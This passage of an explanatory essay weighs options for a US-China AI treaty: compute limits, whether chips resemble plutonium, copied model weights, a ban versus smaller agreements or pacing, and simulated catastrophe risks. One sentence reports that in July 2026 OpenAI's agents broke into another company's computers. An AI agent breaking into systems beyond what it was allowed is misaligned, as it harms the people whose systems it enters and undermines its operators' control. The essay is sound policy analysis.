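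The main lesson still holds despite these doubts, because extra chips make it quicker to break out of a pause. If compute doubled every six months during Finke's five-year agreement, the parties would finish with about 1,000 times as much as they started with. Gan's model leaves out a partial remedy in the 2025 draft, whose council could limit how many AI chips factories make each year. That power may matter more than the exact FLOP threshold.

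### Is a chip like plutonium?

Most of these proposals borrow from nuclear arms control, and the comparison works best for chips. Like plutonium, advanced chips are hard to make and inspectors can count them. TSMC produces about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines its factories need. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because they are out of date within a few years, whereas plutonium remains usable in weapons for many decades.

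The analogy with nuclear material fails for how chips are used. As methods improve, the compute needed for a given level of AI ability falls each year to about a third of the previous year's amount, on the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. If the same were true of plutonium, the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb would shrink to 2.7 kg after one year and 0.9 kg after two. Inspectors would have to search for smaller and smaller amounts, and eventually search people's homes.

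A second difference is that a trained model can be copied. Its abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that its developer sets during training. The IAEA checks for missing plutonium by taking inventory, but an inventory would not reveal the theft of weights, because a thief who copies them leaves the original in place. Developers have already published the weights of many powerful models, and the 2025 draft acknowledges that no treaty can recall them.

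AI chips also have far more civilian uses than plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Companies and hospitals may depend on the same data centres that inspectors want to restrict. An operator can switch a data centre from permitted to prohibited work by changing the software, but cannot turn a reactor into a bomb that way, which is why the NPT could allow peaceful reactors.

In a 2025 review of 43 works that apply nuclear lessons to AI, Hatz defends the comparison despite such differences, arguing that nuclear history can warn against failed approaches and help people imagine ambitious policies. These are good reasons to use the history as a source of ideas, but they do not show that a similar treaty would succeed. The NPT is usually considered a success, even though four more states have acquired nuclear weapons since 1968. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence could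 be fatal, so a treaty only as effective as the NPT would fail by their standard.

### A ban, a smaller deal or no treaty?

The case for a ban rests on the size of the danger. In a 2023 survey, 38 per cent of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperformed people at every task. Scher and colleagues argue that no other industry would be allowed to take such a risk. They want to stop development early because once a model is dangerous to run, inspectors have to check everything people do with it as well as what they train.

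That moment may already have passed. The draft assumes that the models of 2025 are safe enough to keep running, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers. A new version would have to be more intrusive, because it would have to control some uses of existing models. Supporters can fairly answer that this is a reason to act sooner. Their answer to the risk of war, that strikes would be a last resort, is weaker, because an attack on an American or Chinese data centre would be an attack on a nuclear-armed state. The ban also depends on guesses about extinction that governments may never share.

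Smaller agreements require less consensus about the danger. The 2025 draft includes a possible path that begins with them. The United States and China would start by promising not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals. They would then set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most dangerous systems and announce very large training runs in advance. The incident channel of September 2026 already resembles one of these steps. The two countries could also agree on how to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, which would give them comparable results without limiting development.

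Small steps, such as notice of training runs, would not stop a dangerous model. A run could still go ahead after notice was given, much as the Partial Test Ban Treaty left both superpowers free to build more bombs. Negotiators who start small may also find that chips have spread too widely for a stricter treaty by the time they want one. Small steps still look like the better place to begin, because they would give governments practice in checking each other's statements, which a ban would also require, and a failure would do little harm.

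Pacing, or deliberately slowing development, lies between the two. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a "Plan A" in which the United States and China agree in 2029 and pause from 2035 to 2040. That pause is more than three times the maximum length of the one in Gan's main example.

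The details of a pacing rule matter a great deal while a rival is racing. In Gan's simulations, a domestic cap on monthly risk raised the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent, because the leader slowed down at the most dangerous stage of AI development and the follower caught up. A 12-month pause by both countries reduced the chance to 27 per cent, and the same pause by the leader alone reduced it to 29 per cent. Longer pauses did better only if both countries took part. These results assume that all danger ends when the first country completes its development. Without that assumption, even a two-year joint pause left a 79 per cent chance of catastrophe.

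Opponents of any treaty can point to the drawbacks that Scher and colleagues themselves list. The United States would give up its lead, inspectors might learn secrets, and the public would lose some benefits of AI. Honest states would accept these drawbacks, while a state that cheated might avoid them. Governments could instead spend money on defences, such as better computer security and protection against new diseases, which would be useful no matter who built a dangerous model.

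The best reply is that defences may come too late, since an attacker needs to find only one weakness that defenders have not yet repaired. One country also cannot solve the problem by restraining only its own companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. The opponents' objections to a ban with foreign inspectors in every data centre are serious, but they are much weaker against a duty to report accidents.
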